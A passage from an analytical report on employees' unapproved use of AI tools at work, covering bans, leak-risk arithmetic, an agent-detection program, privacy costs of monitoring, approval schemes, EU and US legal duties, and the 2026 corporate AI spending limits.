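If a company enforced a ban on personal AI accounts with a web filter, a broker and data loss prevention, T would be 3/7 and the gap would fall to 0.47, the same as at the "guardrails" level. That reduction would come from the security software, because the model doesn't measure whether a ban itself makes people stop using personal accounts.

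Bello and Hastings acknowledge much of this. They call the model "directional and deterministic rather than empirical" and explain that the share of software in use rises by construction. When they varied some of their assumptions, the score always improved from one level to the next, but they note that the equations guarantee this. They left policies and training out of the calculations because they had no sound way to measure the effects. That was reasonable, but a ban is a policy, so the results can't be used to judge whether bans work.

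The employee's choice described earlier leads to a different answer. Suppose a tool is worth $20 a day to an employee and the employer bans it indefinitely. An employee who obeys the ban for 240 working days gives up $4,800. If the chance of getting caught in that time is 5%, the penalty would have to cost more than $96,000 to deter someone who weighs only these things. At a 25% chance, the threshold falls to $19,200. Losing a well-paid job could cost that much, so a threat of dismissal might deter some people even without blocking software, though a mild warning probably would not.

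Bello and Hastings also argue, independently of their scores, that a ban does not fix the slow or unsuitable official tools that lead employees to use their own. They cite earlier research suggesting that a ban without a usable alternative tends to make employees hide experiments they would otherwise run openly. This is plausible, but it needs evidence of how employees behave.

### What employees do after a ban

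There is little direct evidence on how bans affect AI use. A good study would measure AI use before and after a ban, including use on phones and at home, and compare it with use at a similar company that had no ban. Samsung imposed a ban and later reversed it, but the reports of this contain no such measurements.

PagerDuty's survey comes closest to measuring whether rules against AI use work. Two-thirds of its respondents had used AI against what they believed was company policy, so rules don't stop everybody. But the survey can't show how many people the rules did stop, because that depends on how many would have used AI without them. If that share was also two-thirds, the rules had no effect.

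The surveys also found that many employees conceal their AI use. This does not show that bans cause the concealment, because people may hide their use from a manager even at a company with no ban.

A company's records can make a ban look more successful than it was. Suppose 100 employees use a chatbot on company laptops and the company blocks it. If half of them give up and half move to their phones, the network records will show no use, although 50 employees still use the chatbot.

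Whether the block reduces leaks depends on how good the earlier monitoring was. Say each of the 100 employees tries to paste customer data once a month, and data loss prevention software stops 60% of these attempts. Forty leaks get through. After the block, every attempt on a phone gets through. If 50 people have moved to phones and behave as they did before, the number of leaks rises from 40 to 50. More generally, blocking backfires when

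m > 1 − c

where m is the share of users who move somewhere the company can't monitor and c is the share of leaks that monitoring used to stop. A company with no monitoring has a c of zero, so blocking can't make its leaks worse in this example.

The example is probably too pessimistic, because moving a customer list from a work laptop to a phone is inconvenient, and many people would not bother. The Community Bank employee apparently did get the file onto a personal device, but one case can't show how common this is.

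Netskope's records don't settle the question, because they can't separate the effect of blocking AI apps from that of supplying approved accounts.

### Finding agents on company laptops

Controls designed for chatbots are less useful for AI agents that run on a laptop. Canale and Soulis point out that a network monitor may show only an encrypted connection, not which program on the laptop opened it. They therefore wrote Agent Detector, a program that searches Windows computers directly for agents.

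An agent typically connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programming tools, such as an installer that downloads and sets up a package. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a harmless program that does the same things while connected to a non-AI service. A detector that relies only on this behaviour will either flag both or miss both.

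Agent Detector also checks whether a program is communicating with a known AI service, whether the same program runs commands, and whether the laptop contains the installation or settings of a known AI tool. Its catalogue contains 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. Agent Detector runs once an hour and does not read the content of messages or documents. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge and records the acknowledgement, but it does not block anything.

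Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. It found every agent in most runs and flagged no behavioural twins. Two simpler rules that used only behaviour flagged every twin. Each scan took about 0.15 seconds, so employees are unlikely to notice it running.

These results support the idea that identity helps, but they are a poor guide to how often the detector would be wrong in an office. A detector that correctly ignores all nine harmless programs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 28% (the 95% upper confidence limit, assuming the nine are a random sample). Running the same nine programs five times does little to narrow that range. Canale and Soulis consider the test too small to rank detectors.

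Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce mistaken notices every day when scans are frequent. A company with 2,000 laptops that each run eight scans a day would carry out 16,000 scans daily. If one in 1,000 gave a false alarm, employees would receive 16 mistaken notices a day. This is a good reason to notify employees instead of blocking their software, since a mistaken notice wastes a few seconds but a mistaken block could stop a programmer from working.

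The program's main limits concern timing and coverage. It sees an agent best while the agent is active, and it detected one that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, the chance of finding such an agent at least once in eight scans would be

1 − (2/3)^8 ≈ 96%.

An agent that an employee uses every day should therefore show up fairly soon, while one that runs once, briefly, may not. The program also can't find agents on computers where the company hasn't installed it, so it misses those on an employee's home computer and cloud agents such as Dots.

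After an organisation finds an agent, someone still has to review what it does and which data it can reach, and decide whether to keep it. In Canale and Soulis's proposed growth model, detection helps only if the organisation then removes more tools. Their test used synthetic agents, so it could not measure whether real employees stop using an agent after they acknowledge a notice.

### The privacy cost of monitoring staff

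More informative monitoring is generally more intrusive. A list of web addresses shows that an employee opened a chatbot, and perhaps that it was late at night. The text of their messages could reveal an illness, a complaint about a manager or an application for another job.

Data loss prevention software has to scan harmless messages to find the harmful ones. In the 2,000-person organisation used earlier, 300 people use AI. At Netskope's average rate of 3% a month, the software would detect violations by about nine of them, but it would also scan the messages of the other 291.

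An automatic scan that immediately discards harmless text is a fairly small intrusion. The intrusion is greater when a person has to decide whether an alert is real, because they usually need to read some of the message. In the invented example with 18,000 prompts, reviewers would look at 356 messages a month that broke no rule. If the company stored the alerts with the messages that caused them, it would also have a new collection of sensitive text to protect.

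Agent Detector avoids much of this by not reading content, and employees know from the notice what it has found. But it still creates a record linking a laptop's user to an agent. Without the content, the company also can't tell whether the agent was summarising customer complaints or renaming personal photos.

Monitoring personal devices raises the hardest privacy questions. To detect the Community Bank upload as it happened, the bank would have needed software on the employee's own device, which might also have exposed private messages and photographs. Many employees would reasonably object, and some would hide their AI use more carefully.

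Limiting access to data is less intrusive. Bello and Hastings note that access controls can't govern a personal AI account but do reduce how much valuable information employees can copy into one. If an employee preparing a presentation can get customer totals but not Social Security numbers, the bank has much less reason to monitor their chatbot use at home.

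## Approved tools, faster review and legal duties

Employers can also give staff an AI tool that reviewers have already checked, and make approval quick enough that few people bypass it. They have a legal reason to find out how staff use AI, because several laws impose duties that depend on how an organisation uses a tool, not on how much it paid.

### Why employers might channel unapproved use

People who do a job often know better than their managers where AI would help. A claims handler who retypes the same details into two systems every morning will quickly see a use for AI, while the department head may not know about the retyping. Suppliers design products for needs that many customers share, so people with unusual needs tend to adapt them themselves.

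Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, found that workers who use AI in secret are sometimes "driving bottom-up innovation in some sectors", according to Startup Daily. Before chatbots, Silic, Silic and Oblakovic pointed out that research on shadow IT had mostly studied its harms and neglected its possible contribution to innovation. But when a worker keeps a method secret, colleagues can't copy it and nobody else checks whether it works.

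Review also has costs beyond the reviewers' time. Suppose 50 employees would each gain $20 a day from a tool, and approval takes 15 working days. The delay costs $15,000, ten times the $1,500 of staff time in the earlier example. A review is worth doing when

r × H > C + D

where r is the reduction in the chance of harm, H is the cost of that harm, C is the reviewers' time and D is the cost of the delay. Here C + D is $16,500. If the tool handles customer records, and the review removes a 1% chance of a $2 million loss, it is worth $20,000 and the company should do it. If the tool only summarises public documents, and the worst plausible loss is $50,000, the same reduction is worth $500.

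Nobody knows r in advance, so reviewers have to guess it from the data and decisions involved. H should also include losses to customers, which a company may be tempted to leave out.

### The case against tolerance

If a company approves whatever its staff already use, it rewards the people who ignored the rules. The film-studio manager who bought his own computer in 1980 later bought two more with company money, while a colleague who had queued for a program might still have been waiting. Employees who see this have less reason to ask for approval next time.

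Employees may already benefit from hiding their use of AI. Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI* describes research with 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm, which suggests that employees who do so may get better evaluations. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* reports three studies of a small paid job application, with 1,678 applicants and 477 evaluators. Mandatory disclosure led applicants to hide their AI use, and evaluators gave the best ratings to those who hid it. Both projects studied hidden AI use rather than the use of unapproved tools, but an employee who has to name an AI tool must also admit to using AI.

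Approving a tool afterwards also can't recover data that staff have already pasted into it. Managers who ask about hidden uses will probably hear mostly about the ones that worked, which makes unapproved use look safer and more inventive than it is.

These are good reasons not to approve tools simply because they are popular. They are much weaker reasons not to offer everyone a reviewed alternative, because employees who followed the rules get it too.

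### A company-wide contract and a short list

A company-wide contract brings back the purchase request. At a hypothetical $20 a month each, accounts for 2,000 employees cost $480,000 a year, enough to involve purchasing, legal and security staff at almost any organisation. These staff can negotiate terms that an employee with a free account could not get, such as how long the supplier keeps conversations, how soon it must report a breach and how much notice it gives before turning on new features. IT staff can then connect the product to the company's sign-on system, keep logs, and keep connections to other software turned off until someone has checked them.

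The contract covers the product, but one chatbot can have hundreds of uses. *Managing the Two Faces of Generative AI* (Van der Meulen and Wixom, 2024) therefore recommends a small selection of approved tools, along with rules for using them. One organisation in the study had a list of "always okay" uses, which involve only public information, and "never okay" uses, which involve personal, strategic or proprietary data. Staff who were unsure could ask the team in charge of AI.

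Such a list is easy to remember, but it can forbid useful work that the supplier's contract makes reasonably safe. Under that organisation's rule, an employee could never use AI to answer a customer by name, even if the supplier had agreed not to keep or reuse the data.

The animal health company Zoetis set up an internal "app store" where staff apply for licences, according to MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about 'bring your own AI'*. Each tool comes with guides, training videos and the company's policies. Zoetis encourages employees to submit stories about how they used a tool, so managers can learn about new uses without asking anyone to admit wrongdoing. Its data unit holds office hours twice a week, much like the "micro centers" that companies ran for personal computers.

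This kind of support takes staff. MIT Sloan reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has a 60-person team that supports AI and data work and gives employees a platform for building their own AI products. Van der Meulen and Wixom also warn that licences from several suppliers become expensive once free trials and introductory discounts end.

The briefing's advice draws on discussions with 70 data and technology executives from 50 organisations, and on 23 interviews. Executives can describe a policy well, but they are badly placed to know what staff do in secret, and the briefing does not measure personal-account use.

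Some of the Australian infrastructure managers had found that approved tools can also lead to uses that nobody has assessed. Several managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that executives' enthusiasm for AI implicitly gave staff permission to experiment before formal rules existed. Some said their training did not address shadow AI. A list of allowed tools will not help much if staff have heard only that the chief executive wants more AI.

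### Amnesties and registers

In an amnesty, a company gives employees a set period, perhaps a month, to report unapproved AI use without punishment. Employees say which tool and account they used, what they used it for, and what data they entered. Staff can then delete stored conversations where the supplier allows it, change any exposed passwords, and move useful work to an approved account. The promise not to punish should exclude deliberate theft and cover only use before the amnesty began.

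Removing the punishment may not be enough. An employee who already uses a tool in secret will gain from reporting it only if

q × L > v × w + s

where q is the chance of getting caught, L is the cost of getting caught, v is the tool's daily value, w is the number of days the employee must stop using it, and s is the cost to their reputation. With the earlier figures, staying silent carries an expected penalty of $50, while losing a $20-a-day tool for 15 days costs $300. The employee stays silent even if nobody would think less of them. If they can switch to an approved tool the same day, w is zero, and they report the tool if the damage to their reputation is worth less than $50.

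That damage may stop people from disclosing their AI use. Australian workers who hid it commonly cited a "fear of being seen as lazy" or a feeling that AI was cheating, according to The Week's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025). A promise from the legal department doesn't address either feeling. David Restrepo Amariles, who led the study of consulting managers, urges firms to combine clear policies with incentives for openness, HEC Paris reports.

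Repeating an amnesty weakens it, because if employees think there is an even chance of another one before they get caught, the expected penalty for silence falls from $50 to $25. A permanent way to report small mistakes might work better. Bello and Hastings recommend reporting near misses, among other safeguards.

An AI amnesty doesn't remove an organisation's legal duties to other people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally has 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company that invites employees to report their AI use therefore needs privacy staff ready to assess the reports from the first day. Very little published evidence shows how many employees come forward in an amnesty or whether they stop using the tools they report.

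The answers can go into a register of AI uses. The register would have separate entries for translating manuals and sorting complaints, even if staff use ChatGPT for both. A useful entry lists the person responsible, the tool, the data, the people affected, the checks made and the date of the next review. If a supplier has a breach, security staff can search the register to see which data might be affected.

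Registers go out of date quickly. If 5% of uses change each month and nobody updates the register, 46% of its entries will be wrong after a year. Asking owners to confirm their entries every six months would help, if somebody follows up when an owner has left.

### When every request gets the same review

Directing AI use through official channels produces more requests, which can overwhelm reviewers. Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* that traditional AI governance is "collapsing under the volume" as companies go from a handful of models to hundreds of tools. Several departments review the same request and often reach different conclusions, so teams give up or bypass them. The article comes from Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on this problem, and it gives no data on how many companies have it.

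A long review backlog is plausible. Suppose a company receives 100 requests a month and each takes 20 hours to review. Five reviewers who each work 160 hours a month can finish 40, so the backlog grows by 60 a month. After six months, 360 requests are waiting, which is nine months of work.

Mills and colleagues would instead ask each team a few questions about risk, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards. Software then assigns the request to one of four groups:

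- **Self-service:** common, low-risk uses, which can start within hours without anyone's approval but go on the register. These might be at least 75% of requests.
- **Trust but verify:** uses with higher but familiar risks and proven safeguards, which take days. These might be up to 20%.
- **Strategic review:** high-risk or new uses, which specialists from several departments examine. These might be 5% to 15%, and more at first.
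- **Prohibited:** uses whose risks the company will not accept.

If the company spends five hours on each of 20 familiar requests and 80 hours on each of five difficult ones, it needs 500 hours a month. Its five reviewers have 800 hours, so they can keep up while giving each difficult request four times as much time as before. But if 15 requests need strategic review and 10 need the shorter check, the total rises to 1,250 hours and the backlog returns. The scheme works only if most requests are simple. The percentages are consultants' estimates.

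### Three requests under a graded scheme

This example applies these groups to three requests at an invented company that already has a contract for a business chatbot. Mills and colleagues don't state how long a strategic review takes, so the eight weeks in the example is a guess.

| Request | Group | Main checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public reports | Self-service | Approved tool, public documents only | Same day |
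| Draft customer emails | Trust but verify | Limited customer data, a test, and a person who reads every email | Three working days |
| Screen job applicants | Strategic review | Legal and data protection assessments, tests for accuracy and bias, a trial | About eight weeks |

The employee who wants to summarise public reports fills in a short form. No confidential data is involved, and the summaries stay inside the company and are not used to make decisions about anyone. The form adds the use to the register and includes an instruction to check important figures against the original reports. If the employee answers that some of the reports are unpublished, the request moves to the next group.

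Customer emails contain names and complaints, and a wrong answer could promise a refund that the company doesn't owe. On the first day, a reviewer confirms that the company has approved something similar, that the contract covers personal data, and that the tool receives only the parts of the customer's record it needs. On the second day, staff test 50 drafts based on old complaints. On the third day, the reviewer approves the use if the drafts were good enough and an employee will read each email before sending it.

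That last condition matters even if the test finds no serious errors in 50 drafts, because the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). If the department later wants an agent to send the emails itself, that change needs a strategic review.

Screening applicants affects who gets a job, so it needs the most work. Lawyers and privacy staff spend the first two weeks on the legal duties, the supplier's documents and the data the tool would use. Over the next two weeks, specialists run the tool on past applications and compare its choices with those of experienced recruiters. They also compare acceptance rates between groups of applicants. If the tool accepts 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators adopted in 1978 as a warning sign. The team would have to find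 out why before going further.

In the final four weeks, recruiters make their decisions without seeing the tool's ratings, and the reviewers then compare the decisions with the ratings. The reviewers can still reject the tool. If they approve it, they name a person who can overrule it. They also set a date to repeat the tests, because the supplier may change the model.

The grading depends on honest answers. If four of the 75 self-service requests each month belong in strategic review, where five others go, 44% of the high-risk uses don't get careful review. If each self-service entry has a one-in-ten chance of an audit, reviewers have a 34% chance of finding at least one of the four that month. Auditing entries from recruitment, lending and medical staff more often would improve those odds with little extra work.

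Self-service also lets most new uses start before a person has examined them. In return, the company gets a record of each use and more time to examine the ones that matter.

### Whether approved tools replace personal accounts

Before-and-after evidence that an approved tool reduces personal-account use is limited. The best evidence, Netskope's records, does not separate the effect of supplying approved accounts from the effect of blocking, and the published account of Zoetis's app store contains no before-and-after counts. Part of the problem, as Bello and Hastings explain, is that much of this use happens outside companies' logs, so direct records are scarce.

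A company could test whether an approved tool reduces personal-account use by giving it to 500 of its 1,000 employees, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. An anonymous survey before and after would include use on phones, which network records miss. Suppose personal-account use starts at 30% in both groups, then falls to 12% among those with the tool and 24% among those still waiting. The fall due to the tool is then about 12 percentage points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 18.

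### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for companies that supply AI systems (providers) and for organisations that use them at work (deployers). Both roles apply whatever the system's price. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows that the Act's definition of a provider covers those who supply a system "free of charge".

Since February 2025 every deployer has had a duty on AI literacy, which means staff knowing enough to use AI sensibly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, softened this duty, so employers must now take measures to support literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. No specific level is expected, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. An employer can meet the duty by training everyone, without knowing who uses AI, although the training will be better if it covers the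 tools people actually use.

The Act also bans some uses. Even if the tool is free, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller firms.

Heavier duties apply to high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). As the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and report serious risks. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and deployers must also inform people subject to its decisions.

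These duties are not yet in force. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the December 2027 rules will cover a system already on the market only if it changes substantially after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that buys a screening tool in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet these duties, as long as the supplier makes only minor changes.

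A recruiter who screens applicants with a free chatbot could create a bigger legal problem than one who uses an expensive screening product. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer. Pasting 200 CVs into a chatbot and asking for the best ten might be enough. The employer's position is less clear if the recruiter does this secretly, because the Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Either way, the employer can't assign someone to oversee a system, or keep its logs, if it doesn't know the system is being used.

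Data protection law has a similar weakness. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Automated screening of applicants would usually require this assessment, which covers the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks and the safeguards. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. The employee's plan to use personal data creates the duty to do an assessment, but privacy staff have to know about the plan before they can act on it.

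Public bodies face the same problem. Boucher, Tangi and colleagues surveyed public-sector managers in seven EU countries for *GenAI in the shadows*. They observe that employees can adopt AI tools for their own work without going through the organisation.

### American inventories and bank rules

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required American federal agencies to list what they use AI for and update the list at least once a year. For "high-impact" uses, such as those that determine access to government services, it also required testing before deployment and an impact assessment. An office that pays 42 cents for a chatbot therefore has to report its uses just as it would for a $1 million system.

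But somebody has to collect the entries from each office, and the offices have to know what to report. If an employee drafts letters with a personal AI account, that use is unlikely to appear on the list.

American banks have two relevant sets of guidance. Under the regulators' guidance on outside suppliers, a bank may have a relationship with a supplier without a contract or any payment. A bank that examined only the suppliers it paid would therefore miss some of the relationships the guidance covers.

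The other concerns the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Guidance from 2011 advised banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have models tested by people who did not build them. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates. A spreadsheet that calculates value at risk clearly fits that definition, and a chatbot that estimates a borrower's chance of default probably does too, but a chatbot that drafts an email does not.

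The same free chatbot could therefore need independent testing in one office but not in another. JPMorgan's reviewers could examine the spreadsheet model behind its 2012 loss because the investment office wanted their approval. But if a loan officer asks a chatbot on a personal phone to rate an applicant and records the answer in the file as their own judgement, the bank's model reviewers will have nothing to test.

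## Rising AI bills and the return of budget approval

In 2026 many large companies stopped urging staff to use as much AI as possible and began to ration it, because total bills rose even though the price per token fell. Budget approval returned for the heaviest users, but the review mostly concerned cost. A spending limit high enough for a programmer running AI agents won't flag an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot, which costs far less.

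### How bills rise while prices fall

A bill rises whenever token use grows faster than the price per token falls. In the earlier example, tokens became 75% cheaper, but an agent task cost $5, compared with 20 cents for a single summary at the old price.

A small amount of agent use can cancel the savings from a large price cut. Suppose a department runs 10,000 summaries a year, and a price cut lowers its bill from $2,000 to $500. If it replaces about 300 of those summaries with agent tasks, the bill returns to $2,000. At about 900 agent tasks, or 9% of the total, the bill reaches the $5,000 at which review began in the spending-limit model.

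According to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*, prices per token have fallen by about 98% since late 2022, while companies' AI bills have tripled. If both figures describe the same firms and period, token use grew 150-fold (0.02 × 150 = 3). The true growth was probably smaller, since the average price firms paid fell by less than 98%. If that price fell by 80%, for example, a 15-fold rise in use would triple the bill.

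More than half of chief information officers are spending more on tokens than they budgeted for 2026, according to data from the bank RBC cited in Evident's *AI Ozempic*. Three-quarters expect their spending to rise by at least another 25% over the next year. Token spending by Ramp's customers grew 20.7-fold between June 2025 and July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026), though that figure may include customers who joined during the period.

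The research firm Gartner forecasts that total AI spending will reach nearly $2.6 trillion in 2026, up 47% in a year, according to the newsletter The Deep View. That total presumably includes chips and data centres, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm pays for AI.

### Billing by use

Some of the increase came from a change in how AI companies charge. Under a flat subscription, a firm pays the same for an employee who asks one question a week as for one who runs agents all night. *The Pulse* (Orosz, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had stopped subsidising its plans for large companies. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) reported that GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding assistant, had begun charging customers by the token.

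Switching to token pricing could raise a company's AI bill abruptly. The software company Workato told the Financial Times that its spending rose sevenfold when Anthropic made the change, according to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026). Much of that increase may be the cost of use that the flat fee had previously covered, so it doesn't mean that staff used seven times as much AI.

Billing by use also shows which departments use AI the most. A firm might pay $30 a month for each of 100 accounts in engineering and 100 in legal, or $3,000 per department. After switching to billing by use, it might pay $40,000 a month for engineering and $500 for legal. The finance director then has good reason to question the engineers, but less reason than before to think about the lawyers, who may be handling more confidential documents.

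A metered contract creates a different problem for organisational review because the firm approves it only once. According to PYMNTS, token spending can increase quickly across teams "without anyone approving a specific purchase". Fortune (2026) reports that a retail client of Accenture put an AI recommendation engine into a few pilot stores and received a monthly cloud bill in the millions. Sales were rising, but the retailer had not anticipated the cost. A large bill can lead the firm to resume review, but only after people have started to rely on the tool.

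### From leaderboards to limits

Some companies had encouraged heavy use, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used and that Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft scales back AI tool access as usage costs rise* reports that Uber ranked teams in a similar way.

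An employee at Meta built a dashboard of the company's heaviest AI users. Staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The dashboard closed two days after the technology news site The Information reported the spending.

David Kryscynski, a professor of strategy at Rutgers University, compared this approach to giving every employee a credit card and rewarding those who spend the most. "We're rewarding people for consumption", he told Dobson (2026) in *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar*. Low prices can't be the main reason so much use went unquestioned at these companies, because managers wanted staff to spend more.

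Uber's reversal is the best documented. It used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in the first four months of the year, spending on average at three times the planned rate. The programmer Willison (2026) argues that this was not very surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become. Uber's technology chief said the company was "back to the drawing board", according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

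Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can therefore spend $3,000 a month. The limit does not apply to other AI use, such as an accountant asking a chatbot about a spreadsheet, although some reports describe it as covering everything an employee spends on AI.

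Other firms restricted access to particular products. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on sources and leaks from companies including Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and the bank Citi. Some companies cut off certain models, and Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, adds that AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot.

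Dobson reports that one Microsoft division ordered staff to stop using Claude Code by the end of June. Cost may not have been the only reason, since Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells a competing product. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, Microsoft later limited its engineers' AI spending but insisted it still wanted to be an "AI-first" company.

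Apple cut the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100 for some teams, people with knowledge of the change told Bloomberg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) reports that other teams have only $25 a day and that Apple has encouraged staff to use cheaper models or ones that run on their own devices. Earlier, Apple teams that used far less than their allowance were more likely to be refused replacements for departing colleagues, according to an anecdote in Wccftech's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI*.

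Even Apple's reduced limit lets an engineer spend $48,000 a year, at $200 on each of 240 working days. That is more than the price of the $40,000 online service that would need competing bids and several reviews at GitLab.

Not every company with large bills has imposed limits. An executive in JPMorgan's payments division told the news site Semafor that some of the bank's employees are "spending more on tokens than their salary". He said the bank was monitoring the cost but had no companywide effort to ration AI.

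### Accenture's $29 allowance

The smallest allowance comes from Accenture, which also advises other companies on AI. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal announcement of a change that took effect on October 1. For many employees, Accenture now pays only $29 a month from central funds towards their use of Claude. Some of them had been spending as much as $1,000.

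Accenture employees who need more than $29 of Claude use a month can charge the extra to a project or team's budget code, and those on a Premium plan get $250 of use a week. But Stan (2026), in *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*, highlights the announcement's warning that even employees with a budget code and a licence may lose access later.

Accenture neither confirmed nor denied the $29 figure. A spokesperson told Cox that the company makes AI available to all its people and that its approach is "to provide the right tool for the right work". The figure is probably right, since Cox saw the announcement itself and Accenture did not dispute its contents.

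This arrangement restores something close to a purchase request, because the employee has to find a budget to cover the cost. A project manager may be better placed than central finance staff to ask about data, since the manager should know what the client's contract allows. But the reported announcement doesn't require anyone to ask about data. According to the announcement, Accenture may reconsider a licence because of business priorities, an employee's role, patterns of use or changing workforce needs, all of which concern where Claude is most useful. Accenture may have separate rules about clients' data, but this budget check doesn't enforce them.

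### How concentrated heavy use is

Landymore reports that Ramp found the firms most committed to AI spend an average of about $7,500 per employee each month. That would buy 150,000 summaries per person at 5 cents each, so these firms must be running agents or automated systems on a large scale. The average covers only the heaviest-spending firms, so it is weak evidence of what a typical firm spends.

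Use can be just as uneven within a firm. Meta's dashboard tracked 85,000 employees, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used roughly 280 billion, about 400 times the average. At Ramp's average price for April, 72 cents per million, those tokens would have cost about $200,000. Meta may well pay less, but the estimate is plausible because Landymore mentions an employee at another business who spent over $150,000 in a month.

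Most firms' heaviest users spend far less than that. A company quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* says its heaviest users, a small part of its staff, generally spend no more than about $1,000 a week. The company treats this as an ordinary engineering cost because its engineers earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year.

When a few employees account for most of a firm's AI spending, the firm can easily cut its bill without looking at the rest. Suppose 50 people at a 1,000-person firm spend $4,000 a month each on agents, and the other 950 spend $10 each. The 950 account for less than 5% of the bill. A finance director could reasonably ignore them all, even though they may include everyone who handles payroll, complaints and job applications.

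Non-engineers are sometimes the main spenders. In leaked audio from an internal meeting, Accenture's head of agentic AI strategy said that some of the company's data showed non-engineers driving token use. Cox reports that Accenture was trying to discourage trivial uses, such as turning PDFs into presentation slides.

A finance manager may call that task a waste of tokens, but a security reviewer would want to know what was in the PDF. The Community Bank employee was also preparing a presentation when they uploaded customers' Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI tool.

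### What the limits would catch

The table shows how many of each example task the limits would cover, assuming a price of $2.50 per million tokens and 20 working days a month. The Uber figures are for comparison only, because Uber's limit does not apply to ordinary chatbots.

| Limit per employee | Monthly amount | 5-cent summaries | $5 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers ($200 a day) | $4,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
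| Uber, for each coding tool | $1,500 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Apple, some other teams ($25 a day) | $500 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Accenture, central funding | $29 | 580 | 5 |

Even the Accenture allowance covers 29 summaries every working day. All four limits constrain agents much more than ordinary questions.

A fixed dollar limit allows more use as prices fall, as in the spending-limit model. Ramp's average price fell 41% between March and September 2026, so $1,500 bought about 1.7 times as many tokens.

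### Cost review and risk review

Budget approval covers how much a team spends and whether the result is worth the money, while risk review covers which data the tool receives, what decisions it affects and who checks its answers. At GitLab, one purchase request can start both. The 2026 spending limits restored mainly budget approval.

The next table shows why the difference matters. The tasks are invented, and the costs are again based on $2.50 per million tokens, with about 1,000 tokens per CV and 40 per customer record.

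| Use in one month | Tokens | Cost | Main question for a risk reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 agent jobs that test a program | 800 million | $2,000 | What can the agents change? |
| 400 summaries of public reports | 8 million | $20 | Does anyone check the important figures? |
| Ranking 200 job applicants by CV | 200,000 | $0.50 | Is the ranking fair and lawful? |
| Sorting a list of 5,000 customers | 200,000 | $0.50 | May the supplier receive their data? |

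A $1,500 spending limit would stop only the agents. The two tasks involving applicants and customers could do the most harm, but together they cost a dollar, so even a $29 limit would not stop either one.

Cost is still some guide to risk. Agents use many tokens partly because they take many steps, and an agent that can run commands or send email can do more damage than a chatbot. A surprising bill may lead someone to an agent that needs a proper review. But Evident found that agentic tools make up only about 11% of the AI uses that the 50 banks it tracks have made public. If finance staff look mainly at agents, they will miss most of the other uses.

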